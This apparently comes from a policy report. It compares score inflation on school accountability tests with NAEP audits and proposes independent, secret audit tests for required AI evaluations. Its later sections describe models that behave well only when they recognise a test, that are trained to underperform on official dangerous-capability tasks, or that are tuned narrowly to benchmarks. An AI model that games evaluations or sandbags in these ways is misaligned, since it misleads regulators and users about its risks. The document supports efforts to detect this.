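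Pass rates cannot replace averages here, because the same improvement changes them by different amounts depending on the cut score. If scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by 0.2 SD, the pass rate rises by eight percentage points when the cut score is at the average, but by only two points when it is 1.5 SD below. Two tests with different cut scores would therefore appear to show different gains even if pupils had improved equally on both.

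The subtraction measures inflation correctly only under certain conditions:

1. People want to draw the same conclusion from both tests, such as how well pupils know eighth-grade mathematics.
2. The same pupils take both tests, or samples that represent the same pupils.
3. The difference in how hard pupils try on the two tests stays the same from year to year.
4. Nobody prepares pupils for the audit test. If teachers do, both gains are inflated and the subtraction gives too low a figure.
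5. A given score means the same thing each year on each test.

Comparing gains on the two tests does not require pupils to try equally hard on both. If a lack of effort always lowers their audit test scores by 0.2 SD, the first and last scores fall by the same amount and the gain is unchanged.

### From Cannell's averages to a retest in one district

In the 1980s, John Cannell found that states were all reporting above-average test scores. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town in a radio show where all the children are above average. The publisher of a commercial test gave it once to a national sample and called the middle score the 50th percentile. States then compared their own pupils with that sample. Cannell had no audit test to check these scores against.

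*The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* (Phelps, 2010) reprints Cannell's page on South Carolina. In March 1989 the state's typical fourth-grader scored at about the 70th percentile in mathematics of a sample tested in 1981. Teachers could look at the test booklets beforehand, and the state did not change the questions every year, so Cannell had good reason to suspect that scores were inflated. But he could not measure the inflation, because if American pupils had improved since 1981, most of them could have beaten that year's average honestly.

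Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, checked score gains more directly in a large, poor city district that took part on condition of anonymity. Teachers there felt strong pressure to raise scores, although they faced no formal sanctions of the kind that later became common. The district used one commercial test, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

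The scores are in grade equivalents, so 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade. The national average for third-graders at the time of year when the test was given was 3.7.

| Mathematics test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C in 1990, given by the researchers | 3.8 |
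| The same Test C results, compared with a newer national sample | 3.7 |

The official results dropped when the test changed, then recovered quickly. But by 1990 pupils did about four months worse on Test C than pupils had done when teachers were preparing them for it. Compared with similar national samples, they did about six months worse on Test C than on Test B. It seems that teachers had switched their preparation from Test C to Test B, and that much of the recovery was specific to Test B.

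The reading results were less clear. Scores on Test C had also fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. Test B scores in reading had hardly recovered after the switch, so there was little gain to check.

Pupils might have tried less hard for the researchers. To check this, the researchers gave other pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the official one. Although the results did not count, pupils' scores were within one month of their official results in every subject. Lack of effort is therefore an unlikely explanation for a gap of six months. However, each comparison involved fewer than 140 pupils, and their recent practice on Test B could have hidden a small loss of effort.

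### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky's state test was supposed to match NAEP, the usual audit test, so the two should have given similar results. Koretz reports that in the programme's first two years, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about 0.75 SD on the state test and not at all on NAEP. By the formula, the entire gain was inflation. Koretz and Barron found that after three years, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP, so roughly a quarter of the improvement carried over.

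A gain of 0.75 SD in two years is more than three times the improvement in fourth-grade mathematics that Dee and Jacob credited to No Child Left Behind. Its size alone should have made officials doubt that it was real, even if they saw only the state results.

Texas was a bigger and more political case, because admirers were calling its rising scores the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared the state's test with NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 SD for white pupils and by more, up to 0.49 SD, for black and Hispanic pupils. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 SD and black and Hispanic pupils together gained 0.15 SD. Subtracting the NAEP gains gives inflation of about 0.18 SD for white pupils and up to about 0.34 SD for black and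 Hispanic pupils.

Because score inflation was higher for black and Hispanic pupils, the state test also gave a misleading picture of inequality. The gap between black and white pupils was shrinking fast on the state test, but on NAEP the gap in fourth-grade reading was a full SD in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on narrow preparation. The state test was also so easy for some pupils that they had almost no room to improve, which would have narrowed the gap artificially.

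The researchers also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the other two, with correlations between school averages of 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. But the correlation between school averages on the state mathematics test and the other mathematics test was only 0.02. In these schools, the state results were almost useless for telling which school's pupils were better at mathematics. This result is less reliable than the statewide comparison because the schools were not chosen to represent Texas and correlations from only 20 schools are imprecise.

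In the same year, David Grissmer and colleagues published another RAND report that seemed to contradict this one. As Klein and colleagues describe it, Grissmer's team compared NAEP scores across states, allowing for differences in pupils' backgrounds, and found that Texas tended to score higher than other states. Some people credited its accountability system.

Both reports can be right, because Texas pupils may have done better than similar pupils elsewhere while state test scores overstated how fast they were improving. Texas made unusually large NAEP gains in fourth-grade mathematics. But high scores at one time do not show that pupils are learning faster, so Klein and colleagues also compared fourth-graders with eighth-graders four years later. White fourth-graders in Texas scored 229 in mathematics in 1992, and white eighth-graders there scored 285 in 1996, a rise of 56 points that was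 only two more than the national rise. Black pupils' scores rose by the same amount in Texas as nationally, and Hispanic pupils' scores rose two points less in Texas than nationally.

In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests, then used results on individual questions to look for its causes in Texas. Unlike the state test, NAEP included questions that pupils answered in their own words and allowed calculators or rulers on many others, but these differences did not explain why state scores rose faster. Broader differences in the skills tested and the question format explained the faster rise for fourth-graders but not for eighth-graders.

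Fourth-grade pupils improved most on the kinds of question the state test used. This doesn't rule out inflation, because the same pattern would appear if teachers gave more time to those skills and neglected the rest. Whether to call the result inflation depends on what people wanted to know. The state scores would have misled a parent who wanted to know about children's mathematics in general, but not one who wanted to know whether they had learned the skills on the state test.

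### The newest national estimate

Most of these studies covered a few places over a few years. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compare state tests with NAEP across the country from 2009 to 2024, in reading and mathematics in grades four and eight. They use a statistical model because NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject, so its averages can rise or fall just because of who is in the sample. Their method has five steps:

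1. They calculate how much each state's average changed over two years on each test, in SD. They leave out any period in which the state changed its test or cut scores. They also leave out 2019–22 from the main estimates, because it was three years long and included the pandemic. This leaves 628 pairs of changes.
2. They treat each observed change as a true change plus a random error.
3. They work out how much the NAEP changes would vary between states because of sampling luck alone, and subtract this from the variation they observe. The rest is their estimate of how much the true changes vary. They do the same for the state tests, where luck matters much less because nearly every pupil takes them.
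4. They average the difference between the state and NAEP changes, which they call the bias of the state test.
5. They estimate how closely the true changes on the two tests are correlated.

State scores rose by 0.045 SD more than NAEP scores every two years over the whole period, and by 0.049 SD more if the data start in 2015. The gap was similar in both subjects and both grades. Reardon and colleagues cite larger estimates for earlier years, 0.08 SD both for 26 states in 2003–05 and for Jacob's four states in the 1990s. They did not investigate why the gap shrank, but part of the reason may be that pressure on schools eased after 2011.

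| Period | Average change, state tests (SD) | Average change, NAEP (SD) | Gap (SD) | Pairs of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | +0.094 | +0.038 | 0.056 | 133 |
| 2011–13 | +0.043 | +0.045 | −0.001 | 142 |
| 2013–15 | +0.084 | −0.001 | 0.085 | 26 |
| 2015–17 | +0.033 | −0.007 | 0.040 | 105 |
| 2017–19 | +0.038 | −0.018 | 0.055 | 93 |
| 2019–22 | −0.154 | −0.126 | −0.028 | 122 |
| 2022–24 | +0.050 | −0.002 | 0.052 | 129 |

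In every two-year period since 2013, these states on average reported progress while their NAEP scores stayed flat or fell. The bias therefore affected whether they reported progress, as well as how much.

NAEP's two-year score changes are noisy. Their *reliability* is 0.49, so just under half of the variation between states reflects real differences and the rest is sampling error. Since 2015 the reliability has been 0.38, partly because the true changes differed less from state to state. A state's NAEP change is typically off by about 0.044 SD, almost exactly the size of the average bias.

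Suppose a state's own test rises by 0.06 SD in two years and its NAEP score by 0.01 SD. The gap of 0.05 SD is consistent with ordinary inflation, but also with no inflation. Its standard error is 0.044 SD, so the usual margin of error is about 0.09 SD, and the real gap could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.14 SD. NAEP can show that states in general overstate their progress over two years, but it usually cannot show whether a particular state did.

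In the paper's abstract, the correlation between true changes on the two tests is 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, while the introduction gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9. The results show that the difference comes from an assumption about errors in the state scores.

A correlation is the extent to which two quantities vary together (their covariance), divided by the square root of the product of their separate variances. For the years since 2015, the calculation is

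0.00168 / √(0.00101 × 0.00746) = 0.61.

This assumes that state scores contain almost no error apart from the luck of which pupils took the test. But each year's test has new questions, and examiners can make small mistakes when putting the results on the same scale as last year's. The researchers also had to estimate each state's average from the number of pupils at each proficiency level, which adds some error. If these errors are large, some of the variation in the state results is noise, and the estimate of the true variance falls from 0.00746 to as little as 0.00369. With that lowest figure, the correlation rises to 0.87.

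The figures of 0.47 and 0.61 are therefore minimums for their periods, and 0.87 comes from the most extreme assumption the researchers tried for the years since 2015. States rarely publish the information needed to narrow the range. The average bias stays at about 0.05 SD throughout, so this uncertainty hardly affects the estimate of inflation. It matters more for whether officials can correct a state's results. A correlation well below 1 means that the bias differs between states, so subtracting 0.05 SD from every state's gain would correct some too much and others too little.

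**Combining the two tests.** State results still contain some information, and the researchers use it to predict changes in NAEP. For the years since 2015, the prediction for a state is roughly

−0.008 + 0.22 × (the state's reported gain − 0.041).

The first number is the average NAEP change, and 0.041 is the average gain states reported. If a state reports a gain of 0.14 SD, the model predicts a NAEP gain of only about 0.014 SD. By the model's estimate, these predictions are typically off by 0.025 SD, compared with 0.046 SD for NAEP's own figures in those years.

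Most of the improvement comes from how little true NAEP changes have differed between states lately, so it doesn't show that the biased test is more accurate than the audit test. Predicting the national average for every state would be wrong by only about 0.032 SD, and the state results reduce that error by about a fifth. A method that assumes each state is close to average would also be poor at finding the few states whose results are far from it.

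### What the gap adds up to over ten years

A bias of 0.05 SD every two years would add up to 0.25 SD in a decade. An average pupil would then look like a 60th-percentile pupil from ten years earlier. The five gaps in the table from 2009 to 2019 total nearly as much, 0.235 SD.

Few states kept the same test for ten years, so the five gaps come from different groups of states, and their sum does not describe any actual state. In 2013–15, when many states were adopting new tests, only 34 of the 204 possible comparisons used an unchanged test. The largest gap, 0.085 SD, comes from just 26 pairs of changes.

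Changing the test may also remove inflation that has built up. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, scores fell by half a school year when the district changed tests, then climbed as teachers got used to the new one. If inflation grows fastest in a test's early years and then slows, ten years on one test would produce less than five times the average two-year gap. A state that changed its test every three or four years could have rapid inflation after each change but little in total.

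A longer interval makes the audit more accurate. The error in a NAEP change comes only from the first and last samples, so it is about as large over ten years as over two. If a state's inflation reaches even 0.15 SD over ten years, it is more than three times the typical error, and officials can be fairly confident that it is real. Shorter comparisons can also mislead people about timing. If a state's 2017 sample is unusually strong by chance, its gain from 2015 to 2017 will look too large and its gain from 2017 to 2019 too small.

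### Whether lax security explains the gap

Richard Phelps thinks most of this research wrongly attributes inflated scores to the tests' consequences rather than to lax security. Nearly all the tests in Cannell's study had no formal consequences for pupils or schools. A court had ruled in *Debra P. v. Turlington* that Florida could not deny pupils diplomas because of a test that did not match what their schools had taught, so states stopped using off-the-shelf national tests for that purpose. Schools bought these tests, stored them, gave them to their own pupils and could reuse the same questions for years. Phelps argues that this lax security, and the cheating it allowed, inflated the scores. College-entrance and professional licensing exams have far greater consequences but tight security, and Phelps sees no inflation in them. If he is right, legislators should tighten test security rather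 than change the consequences attached to scores.

Part of the disagreement is over what "high-stakes" means. Phelps applies the term only to tests whose results have direct consequences under law or regulation, which excludes an official's wish to boast about good scores. If stakes include reputation, most of the tests Cannell studied had them, because officials announced the results in press releases. On either definition, Phelps has shown that removing formal penalties does not remove the motive to inflate scores. AI developers who advertise benchmark results have the same motive.

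The argument about security has less support in Cannell's own data. Cannell could not have found inflation on states' secure graduation exams, because those exams had no national sample to compare with. Phelps estimated inflation on the commercial tests by taking how far each state's average was above the 50th percentile and subtracting how far its NAEP score was above the national average. Estimated inflation was 8.9 percentile points in six states with tight security and 10.6 in 12 states with lax security. It was 11.4 points in states that had some other test with formal stakes and 8.2 in states without one. Neither difference is large for so few states.

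Phelps then compared 20 states on several factors at once. States with formal stakes had about 6.5 points less inflation than similar states without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Tight security and new questions made no detectable difference. The strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score, but Phelps had already used NAEP scores to calculate inflation, so a state whose NAEP score was low by chance would automatically appear to have more inflation. Phelps concedes that this was a poor test of Cannell's theory, because states could choose which of their tests to describe when Cannell asked about security.

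The second version of Test B is a better check. If teachers had leaked the official questions or changed answers afterwards, pupils should have done much worse on a version with different questions, but they did about equally well. So they had probably become good at Test B's kind of question.

Cheating would also have to keep spreading to explain the national figures. If 5% of a state's teachers start to cheat and raise their classes' scores by one SD, the state average rises by 0.05 SD, the same as the typical gap over two years. To produce the same gap in the next two years, another 5% of teachers would have to start cheating. That may have happened in Atlanta, but it is hard to believe that it happened across the whole country for a decade.

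A review of studies of preparation courses for the SAT college-entrance exam found gains of 0.09 SD in the verbal section and 0.16 SD in mathematics. Phelps cites it to show that coaching has little effect and describes the gains as "virtually nothing". They are small for one applicant, but the average gap between state tests and NAEP takes about six years to add up to 0.16 SD. If a short course can raise scores that much, a year of lessons built around a state test could easily raise them by 0.05 SD.

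Phelps is right that test security matters, and a gap between scores on two tests does not show how much of the gap comes from cheating. Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and Klein and colleagues did not know how much of the gap in the state's results came from test preparation and how much from other causes.

### Whether pupils' effort or different content explains it

Phelps also objects that researchers are checking a test pupils care about against one they don't. Low-stakes scores vary with pupils' mood and interest, so they may be worse evidence than the scores they are meant to check. Cash raised American pupils' scores in the experiment by Gneezy, List and colleagues, which supports this objection.

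That experiment shows that effort affects the level of a score, but an audit compares changes in scores. Effort could explain a sudden gap when a state first attaches consequences to its test, because pupils may start to take only that test more seriously. For effort to explain a gap that grows by 0.05 SD every two years, pupils would have to try less and less on NAEP, compared with the state test, for decades. Nobody has shown that this happened, though few people have measured effort often enough to rule it out.

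Phelps argues that the results on the second version of Test B count against the researchers, because if pupils did as well when nothing depended on the result, the official test cannot have had high stakes. But the pressure in that district was on teachers, and it could change what they taught all year without changing how hard eight-year-olds tried on test day.

Another objection is that the two tests measure different things. Phelps points out that Arizona expected third-graders to read pie charts and North Carolina expected them to count permutations, and that neither state's standards included the other's requirement. If teachers follow their own state's curriculum, pupils will improve more on the state's test than on NAEP, and parents may be happy with that. Reardon and colleagues accept that the average gap could come from this kind of teaching, from inflation or from both. Different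 content probably matters in reading, where changes on the two tests match less closely than in mathematics. Some states' English tests include writing, which NAEP's reading test does not cover.

This objection is the hardest to answer with NAEP, because NAEP results can't distinguish a topic that teachers neglected because it was untested from one that the state never asked them to teach. Kentucky provides a partial answer, since its test was supposed to match NAEP and its gains on that test were still far larger than its gains on NAEP.

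Koretz and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by writing another test. It covered the same content as Test B and followed the district's own curriculum, but many questions required written answers or had more than one correct answer, which makes them harder for most pupils. The researchers therefore gave both tests in two other districts, one with little pressure on schools and one that used a different official test, to match scores on the new test to scores on Test B. After this adjustment, pupils in the original district scored seven months lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B, and three months lower in reading. Neither a different curriculum nor the harder format can easily explain these gaps.

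Phelps complains that nobody can repeat the study because the researchers never named the district or the tests. The complaint is fair, but districts had reasons to stay anonymous. Many refused to take part, and one that had agreed withdrew a few weeks before the testing because its officials feared the political consequences if the district were identified.

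## Building an audit test for AI evaluations

American researchers could check state test results because NAEP already existed and schools had little reason to prepare for it. AI has no equivalent, so a regulator that wants to check the results of a required evaluation will have to build an audit test or pay somebody else to build one.

### Why one test cannot do both jobs

The economist Derek Neal thinks officials should stop using the same test to measure what pupils know and to judge their teachers. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System to Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) imagines Chicago's fifth-graders taking entirely new questions in 2011 and again in 2012. If the average score rises, either the pupils know more or the questions were easier, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

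Examiners therefore reuse some questions or try out new ones in advance. In many testing systems, a fifth or more of one year's questions reappear the next year. A standard textbook advises examiners to make the repeated questions a miniature version of the whole test. This makes comparisons between years more accurate, but it also makes last year's paper an excellent guide to this year's for any teacher who can get it. Examiners also favour question styles that gave consistent results in trials, so even the new questions resemble old ones.

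These habits do little harm while nothing depends on the scores. When teachers' careers depend on them, coaching spoils the test for both purposes, because scores overstate what pupils know and teachers gain by coaching instead of teaching. In a presentation for The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group, Neal wrote that officials who combine the two purposes "doom themselves to fail at both tasks". He would keep a conventional low-stakes test for tracking achievement, and would judge educators by a separate test with new questions and less predictable formats.

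Neal accepts that some high-stakes tests remain useful despite coaching. Applicants to American graduate schools probably gain few lasting skills from preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam. If strong applicants learn the tricks as easily as weak ones, the exam still ranks everyone correctly. An AI regulator could not rely on this argument, because it needs to know how dangerous each model is, which a correct ranking would not show.

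AI regulators do not have to repeat questions, since they can compare one year's test with the next by running stored old models on both. But a company will study whatever it can learn about a test that decides whether it may sell a model. To measure how much this preparation raised the score, the regulator needs questions the company did not prepare for.

### Audit questions inside the official test

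*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes putting such questions, called *audit items*, into the official test itself, making it a *self-monitoring assessment*. Audit items cover the same domain as the ordinary questions but avoid their predictable features. Some cover content that the test usually leaves out. Others present familiar content in an unfamiliar way, such as a question on Pythagoras's theorem whose answer is not a whole number. If pupils do much better on the ordinary questions than on the audit items, their scores may be inflated.

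Mixing audit items into the regular test has several advantages over using NAEP, which covers only three grades and is not given every year. The same pupils answer the audit and regular items on the same day, and they have no reason to try less hard on the audit items if they cannot tell which ones they are.

The hard part is deciding when to introduce the audit items. If examiners include them in the first year, they learn how scores on the audit items and the regular items compare before coaching inflates the regular scores. But they have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit later, and teachers see the audit items from the start. If examiners wait a few years, they can read the preparation books and write items that the tricks in those books don't work on. But by then they have lost the baseline, so when pupils do worse on the audit items, nobody can be sure whether coaching raised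 the other scores or the audit items were harder.

One remedy is to give both kinds of question to pupils in another state, whose teachers have not prepared them for either. But schools there have little to gain from taking part, and their pupils may have followed a different curriculum or may try less hard. Another remedy is to write several sets of audit items at the start, try them all in the first year and then use one set a year.

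Examiners could instead make the whole test unpredictable. Koretz and Béguin think this is impractical for schools because it would require a great many new questions and make results hard to compare across years. Comparability across years is less of a concern for AI, but examiners would still have to write many good questions.

### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried the idea on New York State's mathematics tests in grades four, seven and eight. New York was a good place to test whether audit items could detect inflation because its scores were already widely accepted to be inflated. In eighth grade, the state average had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as the NAEP average rose over the four years spanning that period, and state officials had publicly called the results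 misleading.

They sorted several years of past questions by topic and looked for topics the state never tested and details that kept recurring. They then assembled four kinds of audit item:

- questions on material that NAEP or Massachusetts covered but New York's standards left out
- questions on New York standards that the state had never tested
- questions that interpreted a narrowly worded standard a little more broadly
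- questions on tested topics that changed the usual content details or presentation

Most came from published tests, including NAEP and state tests in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania.

In one trial, the researchers put six audit items into each version of a practice test that was used to try out new questions and did not count towards anyone's results. Another trial used the official test, so many more pupils took part, but each saw at most four audit items. The third trial was unplanned. The state had lengthened its tests and begun to cover neglected standards, and the researchers treated the questions on those standards as audit items.

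The researchers had no uninflated baseline, so they could not interpret the gap between the two kinds of question directly. Instead, they tested whether the gap was larger for the pupils teachers had most reason to coach, those who had scored up to three points below "proficient" the year before. In fourth grade, it was larger for these pupils in all seven versions of the test that gave usable results, and every difference was statistically significant. In the third trial, the gap was also larger for poor pupils, but by only about a third as much.

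These results are encouraging, but they depend on the questionable assumption that, without coaching, the gap would be about the same for every kind of pupil. When one question is harder than another, strong pupils tend to get both right, weak pupils get both wrong, and those in the middle get only the easier one right. Pupils just below the line may well be in the middle, so some of their larger gap could have appeared without any coaching.

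The method worked much less well in the other two grades, where the results were far less reliable than in fourth grade. A score based on four or six questions is mostly noise, and the difference between two such scores is noisier still. The researchers discarded any version in which less than 5% of the variation in pupils' gaps was real. In seventh grade, most of the audit items were hardly more difficult than the ordinary questions. Koretz and colleagues had kept the changes small so that the comparison would be fair, and some items were probably too familiar to reveal inflated scores. In another case, the ordinary test seemed to have become less predictable, which left little for the audit items to detect.

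An auditor of AI models should therefore use many more questions than the New York researchers could, and make them differ more from the official ones. Both are easier with AI because a model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue.

### A procedure for AI models

An audit of a required AI evaluation could have six steps:

1. The auditor defines in writing the domain that the official result is supposed to describe.
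2. Experts write new questions that cover this domain and match the official ones in difficulty.
3. The auditor keeps the questions from developers.
4. The auditor gives both sets of questions to the same version of the model, under the same conditions and in mixed order.
5. The auditor compares the two scores, allowing for chance and for any known difference in difficulty.
6. The auditor retires used questions and writes new ones.

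**Defining the domain.** In 2001, NAEP's governing board asked a panel how to use NAEP to check state results. The panel decided that any rise on NAEP, however small, should confirm a state's gains, partly because NAEP and the state tests differed in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin object that nobody who reads a mathematics score cares about the format, so the score is misleading if pupils can solve a problem only in the format their teachers drilled.

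AI developers would make the same excuse. Suppose a law requires a test of how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the official test uses multiple-choice questions in English. If the model refuses to help in English but helps in Portuguese, the developer may object that the audit used a different language. The auditor should therefore decide which differences between the official test and the audit matter before seeing any results.

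**Writing the questions.** Unlike New York's researchers, an AI auditor cannot borrow published questions, because models have probably trained on them. Rewording them is not enough. Song and colleagues point out that a developer that removes exact copies of test questions from its training data may still leave paraphrases, pieces of solutions and online discussions. Question writers should also avoid asking a commercial chatbot for help, since that sends the question to a developer.

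The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run secret tests of face-recognition software for about two decades. According to Truong and colleagues, it tests every company's software on the same hidden images in the same computing environment, and often keeps the images secret even after the test. Companies never see the images because they give their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. An AI auditor could do the same if developers handed over their models' weights, or it could run the test on isolated machines at the developer's offices. If it has to send questions to the developer's ordinary servers, it should assume that they are no longer secret after one session.

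If testers allow ten attempts at each official question and one at each audit question, they will find a gap between the two scores even if the official score is honest. The tools, instructions, safeguards and marking rules also have to match. Running both sets together, with the questions mixed, makes it harder for a developer to give the official ones special treatment.

Once the auditor has retired a set of questions, it can publish them so that outsiders can look for errors. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will lose two percentage points, which could look like score inflation. Experts who did not write the questions should therefore answer each one before the auditor uses it.

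### Matching the difficulty

A fair comparison needs two sets of questions that would be equally hard for a model that had prepared for neither. There may be no such model, because developers train every new model on a large part of the internet.

A regulator creating a new official test can avoid the problem by having experts write all the questions at once, then dividing them at random into an official set and several sealed ones. No set is likely to be much harder than another, and the usual margin of error covers the differences that remain. The regulator can then open one sealed set each year. Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests, divides its tests in a similar way. Contestants can see their scores on one part of the test while they work, but their final ranking depends on a hidden part.

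If the official test is an existing public benchmark, the auditor needs somebody to try both sets. Suppose qualified people who have seen neither set score 88% on the official questions and 85% on the audit questions. The audit questions appear to be three points harder. If a model scores 90% and 82%, the auditor can subtract one gap from the other:

(90 − 82) − (88 − 85) = 5 points.

People are an imperfect guide to how difficult the questions are for a new model, because people and models do not always find the same things hard. Older models are a better guide because they are more similar to new ones. The auditor should pick models that finished training before anyone published the official questions, so that the models cannot have memorised them. But an old model may be so weak that it fails almost everything in both the official and audit sets, which would hide a real difference in difficulty.

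It also matters how close the comparison group's scores are to the model's. A difference in difficulty that lowers scores by three points for people scoring near 88% could lower them by about six points for a group scoring near 50%. It is probably best to use both people and several old models. If their results conflict on which set is harder, the auditor should report a range of possible gaps. In any case, the auditor should add the uncertainty in this correction to the margin of error.

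### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose an auditor uses 200 questions in each set, both sets are equally hard, and a model scores 90% on the official questions and 82% on the audit questions. The standard error of the eight-point gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 0.034, or 3.4 points.

The 95% interval extends about twice this far on each side, from about 1 to 15 points. The official score is probably inflated, but the auditor cannot tell whether the inflation is trivial or very large.

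Smaller gaps need many more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between true scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the usual 5% test, an auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions in each set. The figure 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Official score | Audit score | Gap | Questions needed in each set |
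|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points | about 290 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 points | about 680 |
| 90% | 87% | 3 points | about 1,770 |

With only 200 questions in each set, an auditor would have about a 15% chance of detecting a three-point gap, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence against a gap of that size.

These calculations treat the questions as independent, but often they are not. If the writers produce each group of five questions by changing the details of one original, a model that gets one of them right will tend to get the others right too. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25, the multiplier is 2. The 200 questions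 then give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval around the eight-point gap widens to about −2 to 18, which includes zero. Asking each question many times reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but it does not fix this problem because it does not add to the range of questions.

Koretz and Béguin suggest pairing each audit item with an official question on the same content. If a model's results on the paired questions have a correlation of 0.3, the auditor could detect the three-point gap with about 1,240 pairs instead of 1,770.

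A government could afford to write 1,770 short questions, which would cost $885,000 at $500 each. But nobody is likely to write that many realistic hacking exercises, some of which take days to build. With 40 exercises in each set and an official score of 50%, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. An audit of long tasks can therefore catch gross inflation, but the auditor would have to combine several years' results to detect anything smaller.

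### What other kinds of test can and cannot audit

The closest thing to this procedure is GSM1k, a 2024 imitation of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark of primary-school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, describes how people wrote 1,205 new problems without help from AI. The researchers matched the number of solution steps to those in GSM8K and checked the result with human volunteers, who solved about four problems in 15 minutes from either set. When the researchers mixed one new problem with four old ones, other volunteers picked out the new one about 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

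Some models, including several from the Mistral and Phi families, scored up to eight points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that were better at reproducing the text of the old problems tended to have larger gaps, so memorisation probably explained part of the difference.

Later in 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used 100 of the original problems as templates, changing the names and numbers, and found that most models did worse when the numbers changed. By then the best models were solving well over 90% of GSM8K. Joshua Vendrow and colleagues reported in 2025 that errors in GSM8K and other benchmarks were common enough to hide the mistakes models still made. GSM1k is now too easy to audit a leading model, but its method is still good. The method's main weakness is that a faithful imitation of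 GSM8K can reveal memorised questions but not whether developers neglected skills that GSM8K never tested.

**Repeated and varied questions.** An auditor can also ask each question several times, in slightly different versions, and count it as correct only if the model gets every version right. For example, a model might score 97% on a set of easy questions with a single try at each, but 86% under this stricter rule.

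This is a good check on reliability, which matters in any job where one failure does serious harm. But a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵), so the drop from 97% to 86% does not prove that anything inflated the first score. To detect memorisation, an auditor would have to compare single tries at the original questions with single tries at the variants.

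**Samples of real work.** An organisation can give models tasks from its own work and have its staff grade the results by hand. Two models that tie on public benchmarks might score 65% and 82% on these tasks.

This comparison is more useful than the benchmarks for choosing a model for that kind of work. It is weaker evidence that the first model's benchmark scores are inflated, because the two sets of tasks cover different things. The first model's developer may have trained it too narrowly on benchmark-like problems, or the second model may be better at skills the benchmarks do not measure. Researchers face the same ambiguity when they compare state tests with NAEP. A sample of real work also usually has fewer tasks and depends more on the graders' judgement.

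Government institutes also hold private tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, evaluated China's DeepSeek models in September 2025 using both public and private benchmarks, and ran the models on its own servers. Britain's AI Security Institute has built private hacking exercises. These institutes can keep their tests secret and, unlike companies that sell benchmarks, don't have developers as customers. But few of their private tests have a public counterpart known to be equally difficult. If a model scores 80% on a public hacking benchmark and 50% on an institute's exercises, the exercises may just be harder. The institutes could compare the tests' difficulty by giving both to old models and publishing the scores.

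### Safety behaviour

An audit with fresh questions is best at detecting narrow training. It can show that a model refuses the dangerous requests in the official test but doesn't refuse new ones that are just as dangerous.

The audit test cannot detect a model that recognises tests in general. Such a model could refuse every request in both sets, leaving no gap between them, and still help real users with the same things. To catch this, an auditor has to compare test results with ordinary use, for example by checking a random sample of real conversations for dangerous requests that the model answered. That raises serious privacy problems, and the sample may have to be very large. If one conversation in 100,000 includes such a request, finding 100 of them means screening about ten million conversations.

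Tests of dangerous abilities need a check for official scores that are too low as well as too high. If a model completes 20% of the official hacking tasks but 35% of equally hard new ones, the developer may have trained it to fail the official tasks. But if the testers made little effort to bring out the model's ability, it will do badly on both sets and there will be no gap, so a second team that benefits from a higher score would still be necessary.

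### Who should own the audit test

Koretz and Béguin observe that everyone in a school system benefits from rising scores, and that audit items can only leave the reported gains unchanged or reduce them. They conclude that policy would have to change or an independent party would have to take charge of the audit. AI developers and the evaluators they hire have similar reasons to dislike an audit. Even a regulator may prefer not to learn that the test it chose has stopped working. The audit test should therefore belong to a separate public body, such as a statistical agency or a national AI institute, that neither wrote the official test nor decides which models developers may release.

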